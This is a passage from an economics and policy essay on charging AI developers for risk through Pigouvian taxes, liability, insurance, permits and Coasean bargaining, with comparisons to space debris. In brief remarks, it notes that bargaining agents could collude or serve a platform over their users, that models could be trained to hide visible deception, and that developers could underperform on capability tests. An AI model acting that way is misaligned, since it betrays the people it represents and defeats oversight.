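That makes the charge harder to pass into law. If the $150 million is spread over 300 million people, each gains 50 cents a year, while ten companies lose $10 million each and can afford lobbyists. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Developers might therefore support a charge that protected them from each other's accidents, though it would cover only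 part of the harm to the public.

### Whether the victims get the money

A Pigouvian charge changes the company's behaviour whether or not the victims receive the money. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could give the revenue to the people affected, or spend it on education, infrastructure and the oversight of AI.

Paying victims according to their losses gives them less reason to prevent those losses, as with Coase's farmer beside the railway. A hospital that expects full compensation after a cyberattack has less reason to keep backups. A fixed payment to every hospital avoids this problem, because a hospital that prevents an attack still receives it. But a fixed payment gives too little to the hospitals that are attacked, so the government has to choose between compensating victims fully and encouraging them to protect themselves.

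### A company worth less than the damage it could do

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss from liability is only $100 million a year. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes.

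An ex ante charge, which the company pays before any harm occurs, can close this gap. The charge should be $500 million a year if it replaces liability. If liability stays in force, it should be $400 million, because at $500 million the company would pay twice for the same risk.

Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $250 million, so the company ought to install it.

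| Rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Company's saving | Does it install the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Liability and a flat $400 million charge | $500 million | $450 million | $50 million | No |
| Liability and a charge that halves with the risk | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | Yes |

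The flat charge does some good because it stops the company from running a system that earns less than $500 million a year, but it gives the company no extra reason to be careful. It would also block a system that earned $480 million, although that system would be worth $30 million a year to society with the safeguard in place.

Liability gives a company even less reason to adopt a safeguard that makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Limiting the loss to $2 trillion would reduce the expected harm by $300 million a year but save the company nothing, since a loss of either size would bankrupt it.

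The figure of $1 trillion is also generous. Trout notes that many AI start-ups' assets are mostly software, reputation and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. If only $200 billion remained after the disaster, the threat of liability would cost the company $20 million a year. (As Guerreiro and colleagues showed, an optimistic developer would discount it further.)

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on how much it owes. In 2025 Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout thought it would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose stock-market values were in the low trillions, would probably survive it. A $5 trillion loss is 250 times as large, and probably more than any of these companies could pay.

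### Making the rate follow the risk

The United States has already charged the nuclear power industry for risk in a way that did little to reward care. The government promised to cover some of the losses from nuclear accidents and charged each plant a fee for this protection. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains that the fee was the plant's maximum power output times a fixed number. Once an operator had built the plant, it could not lower the fee by doing more to prevent accidents.

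In 2024, Trout proposed charging AI developers a compulsory fee based on estimated risk, which amounts to a Pigouvian charge. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay it for each training run. To set the rate, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them according to a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the formula rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. If 30% of experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 but respondents had expected only 10% to do so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same.

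A developer has a reason to report a low risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its own fee. That deals with the conflict of interest, but experts who have never seen a disaster of this kind could still all be wrong. Trout's sample question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey covered only that, a developer would pay the same rate with or without a new safeguard, much as the nuclear operators did. For the rate to reflect safeguards, the survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions.

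The revenue would not pay for the disaster either. At $500 million a year, a fund would need 10,000 years to collect $5 trillion, ignoring interest. Spending the money on prevention makes more sense, and Trout would use it to top up developers' contributions to safety research. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This favours research that many developers find useful, although one company could cheat by splitting its contribution among several names.

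### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would keep liability and make it apply before the catastrophe. His first proposal in *Your AI Breaks It?* is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer took reasonable care. Current negligence law usually requires victims to prove that the developer neglected an established precaution, which is little help when the established precautions aren't good enough.

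Under strict liability alone, victims can't collect more than a company has. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system recruiting patients for a risky drug trial manipulates them into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk it took that a similar system would do something catastrophic.

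*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, C_P is this victim's loss, and C_T is the total loss of all the victims who can sue. E_P measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P over all the injuries.

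In the running example, N is the $400 million that liability does not cover. Suppose the system deceives patients, causing injuries that cost them $30 million, and makes billing errors that cost customers $10 million. If E_P is 1 for the deception, which reveals more about the danger, and 0.2 for the billing errors, the average weighted by loss is 0.8. The company then pays the patients $400 million × 0.75 × 1/0.8, or $375 million, and the customers $25 million.

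These sums assume that a near miss is sure to happen. If near misses happen k times as often as catastrophes, the punitive damages for each near miss have to be $4 trillion / k. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, that is $4 billion, which a large developer can pay, but with ten it is $400 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are too rare, and says that governments might then need to approve systems in advance, as they do with medicines.

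A worse problem is that companies could make near misses rarer without making catastrophes rarer. A developer might train its model to avoid small, visible deceptions without fixing the underlying fault. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says courts should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophe. But this weight affects only the damages for accidents that happen, so a company that hides every warning sign pays nothing.

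Trout adds in a 2024 paper that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also warns that a company might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that liability suits AI better than a tax does, because the risk a particular decision adds is hard to see, while the harm may be traceable afterwards. This is a good argument for ordinary damages but a weaker one for punitive damages, because a jury would have to estimate N, the same hidden risk a tax official would. Weil also wants the jury to judge that risk by what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision, so the accident itself may not help much with the estimate.

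### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the others should pay the remainder. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, as calculated by a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, each worth $1 trillion, and all five must pay $1 trillion if any one of them causes the disaster. Each developer then expects to lose $100 million a year from its own system and $400 million from its rivals' systems. Together they bear all of the expected harm, so they have the same interest in each other's behaviour that satellite operators have.

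However, a developer that halves its own risk still saves itself only $50 million a year. Its rivals save the other $200 million, so they would have to persuade it to install the $200 million safeguard, perhaps by sharing the cost. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety standards and share tools. This is plausible with only five developers, but they would have to show each other how their systems work. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law in case courts treat such agreements as collusion.

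The usual objection is that a company will take more risks if others share the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. Its incentive to be careful is then no weaker than under ordinary liability, where it also can't lose more than everything it has. A stronger objection is that a reckless developer could bankrupt a careful one that had no power to stop it. The formula would give the careful developer little protection, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care.

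The industry's combined wealth also limits how much compensation it can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than three times what these five developers could pay together.

### Insurers step back

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for risk in advance, but in 2026 many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. Most business policies predate the spread of generative AI and cover losses from it only because they don't exclude them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. It also cites a finding that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

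Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. For other policies, including those that protect company directors, the insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI.

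Standard clauses let insurers exclude AI risks, but in July 2026 an executive who helped write them did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who works on insurance disputes expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead. A few specialist insurers already sell AI cover. According to CSIS, they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy only about $300 million of cover, which is 0.006% of a $5 trillion loss.

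Insurers' main fear is that a shared exposure could cause losses for thousands of their customers in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more claims from the same AI provider's mistake.

### What an insurance requirement could do

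Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues in the 2025 paper that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If the law required about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would buy their policies from insurers they own, which would have little reason to challenge them.

Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, from an insurer that none of them owns alone. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so Trout suggests that developers form a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and that the government threaten to make the insurance industry provide the coverage if the developers don't.

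In the running example, a $2 billion policy adds almost nothing to what the developer pays for the worst risk. The disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost the insurer $2 billion, so the insurer should charge $200,000 a year for that risk, but the expected harm is $500 million. Insurance helps more with smaller catastrophes and smaller developers. Trout agrees that insurance would do little about the largest developers' inability to pay, and relies more on insurers studying risks, inspecting developers and requiring precautions.

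In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do this work well, because insurers have done it badly for cyberattacks. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Customers who improved their security often paid no less. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, after which they doubled or tripled many premiums. For AI, they would have even less data and less agreement about which precautions work.

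Trout replies that crude premiums still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, and that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections. The first reply is correct, but a crude premium works like the flat charge in the earlier table, which limits the number of systems but doesn't get the safeguard installed. The second depends on insurers knowing which protections to demand. Schwarcz and Wolff would have governments first require companies to report incidents, so that insurers and regulators can learn from them.

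Someone also has to cover losses above the insurance limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends copying the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that act, insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes may let private companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses.

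The numbers support this warning. If AI companies owed nothing beyond $13.5 billion, the threat of a $5 trillion disaster would cost them a combined $1.35 million a year, compared with $100 million for a single company under ordinary liability. Weil similarly argues that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. A government that took on the top layer of losses would have to charge a rate that fell with the risk, or it would make the original problem worse.

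### Losses that money cannot repair

A charge has one advantage over liability when the harm is death, which is that a government can collect it while everyone is still alive. A court can't compensate a person who has died, and no one could sue over human extinction. To set the charge, the government would have to decide what a life is worth. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so the developer of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe $80 billion.

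But a company expecting to earn $100 billion would pay the $80 billion and go ahead. A value of $10 million per life can be reasonable for choosing between road designs, where each person runs a small risk and almost everyone survives to enjoy the benefit, but that does not justify multiplying it by everyone on Earth. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and nobody would remain to receive the money or correct the estimate. A limit on such a risk is easier to defend than a price. A charge could still apply below the limit to give developers a reason to reduce the risk further.

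Some lesser harms raise the same difficulty. Faivre and Cen think that violations of rights, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. If an employer's AI system rejects applicants because of their race, it violates their right to fair treatment, and the law should not excuse that even if the employer gains more than the applicants lose. A tax would let the employer violate that right as long as it paid.

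### When a fee becomes permission

A fee may also change how people think about the behaviour it is meant to discourage. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence, from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child still there after that. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The centres removed the fine at the start of week 17.

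| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared some unknown punishment, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

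An economist would reply that the fine was too low. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so 10 shekels was a bargain for a parent who was an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The economist could add that a correct charge is supposed to be a kind of permission. If a parent gladly pays the full cost of a teacher's time, the extra lateness is no failure. (In Haifa the money went to the centre's owner and the teachers who stayed late got nothing, so the parents were paying the wrong person.)

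This reply is convincing when the charge covers the whole harm and money can repair that harm. It is less reassuring for AI, because a regulator could easily set the charge ten times too low. Suppose the company in the running example installs the $200 million safeguard voluntarily, out of conscience or concern for its reputation. The government then charges a tenth of the expected harm, which is $50 million a year without the safeguard and $25 million with it. If the company decides that paying the charge settles its obligations, it will remove the safeguard and save a net $175 million. The treasury collects an extra $25 million a year, and the expected harm rises by $250 million.

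The way parents responded to a ten-shekel fine is weak evidence of how a board of directors would respond to a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars. But some of AI companies' present caution is voluntary, and the Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine ended. A government that plans to start with a low charge and raise it later should take seriously the risk that the low charge could lastingly weaken that caution.

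Small penalties can have the same effect. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's 2025 law on advanced AI, S.B. 53, caps financial penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. That is a trivial amount for a company worth $1 trillion.

If the second explanation of the Haifa results is right, a charge should be backed by the threat of a more serious punishment. A regulator could require certain safeguards and charge only for the risk that remains once they are in place. If a company removed those safeguards, the regulator could order it to withdraw its system, however much it had paid.

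## Property rights, permits and bargaining

To set a corrective charge, an official must be able to estimate the harm. Salter (2015), in *Space Debris*, doubts that any regulator knows enough to set the right tax, and adds that a regulator who did know enough might have little to gain from setting it. Coase's alternative is bargaining, which leaves the estimate to the people involved, who lose money if they get it wrong. But they can bargain only if someone holds a right that can be sold, and the law mostly prevents anyone from holding such a right in orbit.

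### Who can own a piece of orbit

*Celestial Anarchy*, which Salter wrote with Peter Leeson in 2014, interprets the Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims as also preventing governments from backing their citizens' property claims in space. The paper argues that this need not matter, because people on Earth have often enforced property rights without a state.

A geostationary position is the closest thing to property in orbit. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and regulators can allocate positions one by one. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, allocates them internationally. According to Cahill, writing in the Wisconsin International Law Journal, developing countries wanted positions reserved for them in advance, while rich countries and large companies opposed the idea. Tonga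 managed to acquire six positions.

In the United States, the FCC gave orbital positions away. Macauley and Portney describe in *Slicing the Geostationary Pie* how it compared 21 applicants on their technology, finances and commitment to the public interest. Giving a position away isn't necessarily wasteful if the recipient can sell it, because it can still end up with whoever values it most. If resale isn't allowed, that happens only when officials choose that applicant in the first place.

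Low orbits are much harder to divide, because satellites there constantly cross one another's paths. Salter asks whether a right would cover a volume of space, and if so how large, and suspects that nobody could define such rights even in principle. He also cites the economist Harold Demsetz's point that some rights cost more to define and enforce than they are worth.

Salter's figures show how this could happen. He cites estimates that an average collision destroys $30 million at once and does another $200 million of damage to existing space assets through its debris, and that a spacecraft's lifetime chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000. The debris risk from one satellite would then cost less than $200,000 in total. Split among 100 operators, that is less than $2,000 each, which would not pay for much legal advice. (Orbit was far emptier in 2015, so the stakes are probably higher now.)

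### Clear rights that block a clean-up

The law can decide who has to deal with debris even if nobody owns an orbit. Following Coase, Salter would give the job to whoever can do it most cheaply. If satellite owners had to bear all their own losses, they would buy better shielding, more manoeuvrable craft and more insurance. But some satellites would still break up, and insurance stops working once damage is nearly certain, so Salter concludes that governments probably have to act too.

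The existing treaties are not much help. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country pays for any damage its space objects do on the ground or to aircraft, but for damage in space it pays only if it was at fault. A satellite owner therefore has to trace the fragment to its source and show that somebody was careless. Salter considers pieces between 1 and 10 cm the most dangerous, because many are too small to track and avoid. The 2009 collision created more than 200,000 pieces larger than 1 cm.

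Larger debris often has a known owner. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, countries keep jurisdiction over whatever they launched, so an American company can't remove a dead Russian rocket without Russia's permission. By Salter's figures, China, the United States and Russia were responsible for about 95% of debris, so there are only three main parties and their rights are clear. But each can hold out, refusing a worthwhile deal to extract more, perhaps on some unrelated dispute. The debris is also valuable as scrap, since old upper stages contain about 1,000 tons of aluminium that would cost $5 billion to $10 billion to launch again. If a removal goes wrong, the country that attempted it may also owe damages.

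Salter suggests that the United States could avoid some of these negotiations by applying the maritime law of salvage to its own debris.

### Trading permits in orbit

A tradable permit scheme is often called cap-and-trade. In the small satellite model, the government could issue permits for the best fleet of 1.41 satellites instead of charging for each satellite. Each permit would sell for 0.74, the same as the right charge, because that is the profit a satellite earns in a fleet of that size. An auction would bring the treasury the same 1.04 as the charge. If the government gave the permits to existing operators, they would keep the 1.04 and newcomers would have to buy from them.

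The Space Review's *Security and sustainability in space* proposes capping the number of pieces of debris rather than the number of satellites. From 2030, each launching country would receive credits for a certain number of pieces. Its companies and agencies could trade these credits, and the country could earn more by removing debris. A country over its cap would pay $100 for each excess piece of at least 10 cm, rising to $200 in the 2060s.

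These fines are far too low. According to The Space Review, the 2009 collision produced 1,800 fragments, so the fine would be $180,000, while debris from an average collision causes an estimated $200 million of damage. The count would also leave out more than 99% of the pieces larger than 1 cm. A higher fine would correct the amount, but these pieces would still go uncounted.

Debris also differs from the pollution that governments designed these schemes for. A power station's operator knows roughly how much the station will emit and can buy permits beforehand, but a satellite operator finds out how many debris credits it needs only after an accident, so the scheme works much like liability. Permits for each satellite-year in orbit would avoid this problem.

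Cobey (2026), in *Decluttering the Orbital Commons*, proposes modelling a scheme for private American companies on the Acid Rain Program, which created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. LSE's *Climate change policy as a guide for orbital debris policy* identifies free-riding between countries as the main obstacle to copying the program's success, since a country that stays out still benefits from cleaner orbits. The Space Review adds that an American law would probably stop NASA from trading with China. Scuderi, writing for the OECD, finds that nobody yet knows whether taxes or permits would suit orbital pollution better.

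### A right to deploy, or a right to be free of the risk

The law could give AI developers a right to deploy, and anyone who objected would have to pay them not to. Or it could give everyone else a right to be free of the risk, and developers would have to buy their consent.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of choice constitutional in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He points out that poor people may sell a right cheaply because they need the cash, and that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Suppose a person would pay $5 to avoid a risk but would want $50 to accept it, and imposing the risk is worth $20 to the developer. Even if negotiating is free, the outcome then depends on who holds the right. The person bears the risk if the developer holds it but not if the person does, because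 neither would pay enough to buy it from the other.

Bargaining suits two firms whose AI agents share a tool registry, an online list of software the agents can use. Firm A keeps adding tools, and faulty ones cost Firm B an expected $300,000 a year. A could prevent this loss by spending $200,000 to test its tools, or B could prevent it by spending $120,000 to isolate its agents. If A has a right to deploy, B isolates its agents at its own expense. If B has a right to be free of the risk, A can pay B between $120,000 and $200,000 to isolate them.

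Even two firms can fail to agree if one has private information. Suppose B has the right, and A thinks isolation would cost B either $120,000 or $180,000, with equal probability. A makes a single offer. B would always accept $180,000. B would accept $120,000 half the time, and otherwise A would test its tools for $200,000, so the lower offer costs A $160,000 on average. A therefore makes the lower offer, and half the time it spends $200,000 to avoid a problem that B could have avoided for $180,000.

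Giving A the right to deploy would prevent this waste, because B knows its own costs and would isolate its agents. If A could test its tools for $50,000, it would be better to give B the right, because A would then test them without negotiation. Who gets the right first matters most when bargaining might fail. The registry's operator could also set rules for both firms, as landlords do for neighbouring tenants.

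### One developer and five million bystanders

Suppose an AI system earns its developer $20 million a year and exposes 5 million people to an expected loss of $6 each, or $30 million in total. Society would be better off without the system.

If the developer has a right to deploy, the bystanders could pay it $20 million, or $4 each, to withdraw the system. But if finding them and collecting the money costs $3 a head, each would have to pay $7 to avoid a $6 loss. Even if collection were free, many would be free riders, letting others pay and enjoying the result, because one person's $4 would barely affect whether the deal succeeded.

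If the bystanders have a right to be free of the risk, the developer would have to pay them at least $30 million to enter the market, so it would stay out, which is the right outcome. A system that earned $50 million would be worth running, and the developer could compensate everyone and still keep $20 million. But the developer would need all 5 million people to agree, and any of them could hold out for a large part of that $20 million. If each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that everyone accepted would be 0.7%.

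| | Right to deploy | Right to be free of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to organise a deal | Bystanders | Developer |
| Who pays | Bystanders | Developer |
| Main obstacle | Free riders | Hold-outs |
| Likely mistake | Harmful systems stay in use | Useful systems never start |

The law could stop hold-outs from blocking a deployment by letting the developer proceed without their consent if it paid an amount set by a court or regulator. That may well be the best arrangement, but an official would again have to estimate the harm.

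### Letting AI agents negotiate

Krier argues that AI agents could make mass bargaining practical. Everyone would have an agent that could use their preferences to negotiate with millions of others in a split second. In one of his examples, a delivery lorry's agent finds that a street is expensive to enter because a child there has asthma, and either pays the residents a fee or reroutes the lorry. In another, the agents of 10,000 people near a factory immediately form a coalition and name a price for its pollution.

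In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues likewise expect agents to cut transaction costs sharply. They mention that Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, has a service that lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. They describe its logic as Pigouvian, but the service is also a small working example of property rights, since the owner sets the price and can turn agents away.

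In the bystander example, agents might cut the cost of reaching each person from $3 to one cent. Paying the developer to withdraw would then cost each person $4.01 and save $6, so a deal would be worthwhile.

Free riding would still be a problem, however. The agents could sign a contract that took effect only if 4 million people agreed to pay $5 each, but anyone who expected 4 million others to sign would do better by staying out. Requiring all 5 million people to sign would prevent free riding but bring back the hold-out problem.

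Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says members gain nothing by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price.

This is not generally true. If three members would accept $10, $20 and $60, and all must agree to the same payment, the price is $60 each. The third member sets that price and could raise it by claiming to need $70. The club's total price of $180 would also drive away a developer willing to pay $150, even though the members' minimums add up to only $90. Members gain nothing by exaggerating if the developer names a price first and they can only accept or refuse it, but then someone has to decide whether to overrule those who refuse.

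Krier would also tax people who keep naming very high prices, charging them a regular percentage of what they ask. At 2% a year, someone who asked for $10 would pay 20 cents. Someone with a serious illness who needed $50,000 to accept the risk would pay $1,000 a year, so the tax would penalize people who are really vulnerable as well as those who are bluffing.

### Problems that remain when talk is cheap

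Copyright gives some idea of how bargaining goes when the rights are unclear. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and copyright holders by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. Developers and copyright holders are also fighting dozens of lawsuits over whether training on copyrighted work requires a licence. AI agents could help individual writers negotiate, but they can't settle that question. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of losing $1 million in court will offer at most $500,000 plus the legal fees it would save by settling.

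Unknown risks are a bigger problem for bargaining. People know roughly what diesel fumes do. But if nobody knows whether an AI system will cost each bystander 60 cents or $60, millions of agents can agree on a price within seconds and still get it badly wrong. The developer probably knows the most about the system, and it pays less if bystanders underestimate the danger.

People who are not yet born have no one to bargain for them. An owner who can sell a permanent right has some reason to protect its future value, but at a 5% interest rate, a $1 million loss a hundred years from now lowers the right's value today by only about $7,600.

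The agents could also fail or work against the people they represent. Jurcys and Fenwick warn of miscoordination, conflict and collusion. For example, several developers' agents might agree to keep payments to bystanders low. They want human institutions and technical rules to supervise the bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent supplied by a platform may steer users towards choices that serve the platform. This would be a particular problem if a bystander's agent ran on a model from the developer it was bargaining with. People could also use fake identities to collect extra payments. At $6 per bystander, someone who posed as 1,000 people would collect $6,000. Systems that prove someone is a unique human, for example by scanning the iris, could stop this, but a very large number of people would have to join.

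Some of the effort of negotiating is useful, too, because it limits how many offers people make. When AI makes applying for jobs almost effortless, employers receive far too many applications, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. A developer that received 5 million counter-offers a day might need the same protection.

Krier accepts that mass bargaining doesn't work for catastrophic risks. Someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and Krier thinks the state has to prohibit such actions outright. Bargaining therefore seems best suited to familiar, fairly small harms that money can repair.

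### What AI permits would limit

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the electricity that companies use to run AI models. The permits are meant to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, which could earn money by selling spare ones. The scheme leaves out training and does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a company running an efficient but dangerous model could have permits to sell.

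It might not even limit computing. Each company would receive

free permits = O × B × C,

where O is how much computing it uses, B is a benchmark for the power each calculation should need and C is an adjustment that officials can make. Bornstein and Bedi prove that the scheme reduces computing, but their proof treats a company's free permits as fixed, while this formula gives more permits to companies that compute more.

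A simple version of their model shows why this matters. Suppose a company that uses x units of computing loses 1/x through its AI model's errors and pays 1 per unit, so its best choice is x = 1. If permits trade at 0.5 per unit and its free allowance is fixed, another unit costs 1.5, because the company gives up a permit it could have sold. It cuts x to 1/√1.5, or 0.82. But under the formula, with C = 1, a company that needs a fifth less power than the benchmark receives permits for 1.25 units for each unit it uses. It sells the surplus for 0.125, so another unit costs only 0.875, and x rises to 1.07. The scheme still rewards companies for saving power per calculation, but it has no firm cap on the total.

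Plan A, a course of action recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, includes a firm cap. The United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how, under the plan, countries would limit the production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidders and share the revenue among their citizens. The paper treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a universal payment, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

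The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a 2032 cap for the United States of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, with robot permits at around $200,000 each. At that price, the American robot permits alone would be worth about $16 trillion. The reviewer sees no obvious way for the United States and China to agree on shares. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on the number of robots and chips each country already had.

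Neither a robot permit nor a chip permit depends on what the owner does with the machine. A separate proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes the option of limiting the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit is more directly related to the danger, but it would be a rule for every company rather than a permit they could trade.

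### Could a permit cover the risk itself?

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) contains the closest proposal. A regulator would cap the computing available for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. Each developer would need permits equal to its computing multiplied by its risk multiplier.

Suppose two developers each want 100 units of computing. The one with strong safeguards has a multiplier of 0.5 and needs 50 permits, while the one with weak safeguards has a multiplier of 2 and needs 200. At $1 million a permit, the second developer pays $150 million more, which gives it a strong reason to improve its safeguards. Christoph acknowledges that computing is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up their training to stay below the threshold.

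A purer version would define each permit as the right to impose $1 million of expected harm a year. The developer in the earlier example, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss, would need 500 permits. So would a company whose systems helped criminals steal $500 million every year. If the second company closed and sold its permits to the first, expected harm would stay the same. But a small chance of an enormous loss, which money probably couldn't repair, would replace a steady loss that money could repair.

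A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so companies can trade carbon permits safely. To make AI permits comparable, a regulator would have to issue separate ones for fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. Each market might then have only a handful of traders, and one of them could buy up permits to keep its rivals out. For connected systems, the number of permits a company needed would also change whenever other companies' systems became more or less likely to pass failures on.

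The total would also be only as reliable as the regulator's estimates. If a regulator issued permits for $500 million of expected harm but its estimates were ten times too low, developers could impose $5 billion of expected harm while complying with every rule. Permit prices would not reveal the error, because buyers would care only about how many permits the regulator required.

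## What can be measured, and who can collect

Taxes and permits must both be based on something a regulator can measure. If the regulator cannot measure the risk from an AI system, it can use a proxy, which is something easier to measure that should rise and fall with the risk. Mass and altitude are fairly good proxies for the risk from a satellite.

AI has no equally good proxy. Of the five candidates below, the easiest to audit generally have the least to do with harm.

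| Tax base | Link to harm | Auditing | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and looser each year as training becomes more efficient | Fairly easy with access to company records | Train more efficiently, or abroad |
| Tokens | Weak, because uses differ so much | Possible for hosted models, very hard for private copies | Under-report, or run a private copy |
| Chips | Very weak, since the same chip can run almost any model | Easy at the first sale, harder afterwards | Buy or rent chips abroad |
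| Revenue | Very weak, and absent if the developer gives the model away | Easiest, since tax offices already do it | Book the revenue elsewhere |
| Measured capability | Closest, though users and safeguards matter too | Hardest | Do badly on the test, or stop just below a threshold |

### A token tax on a publisher and a criminal

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on a token tax, a point-of-sale surcharge on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that bills a customer $1 owes the government 10 cents. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments will lose if AI displaces workers. It may suit that purpose, but it would be a bad way to charge for risk.

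Suppose a publisher uses a model to translate novels, a criminal uses the same model to plan ransomware attacks, and both pay $5 per million tokens.

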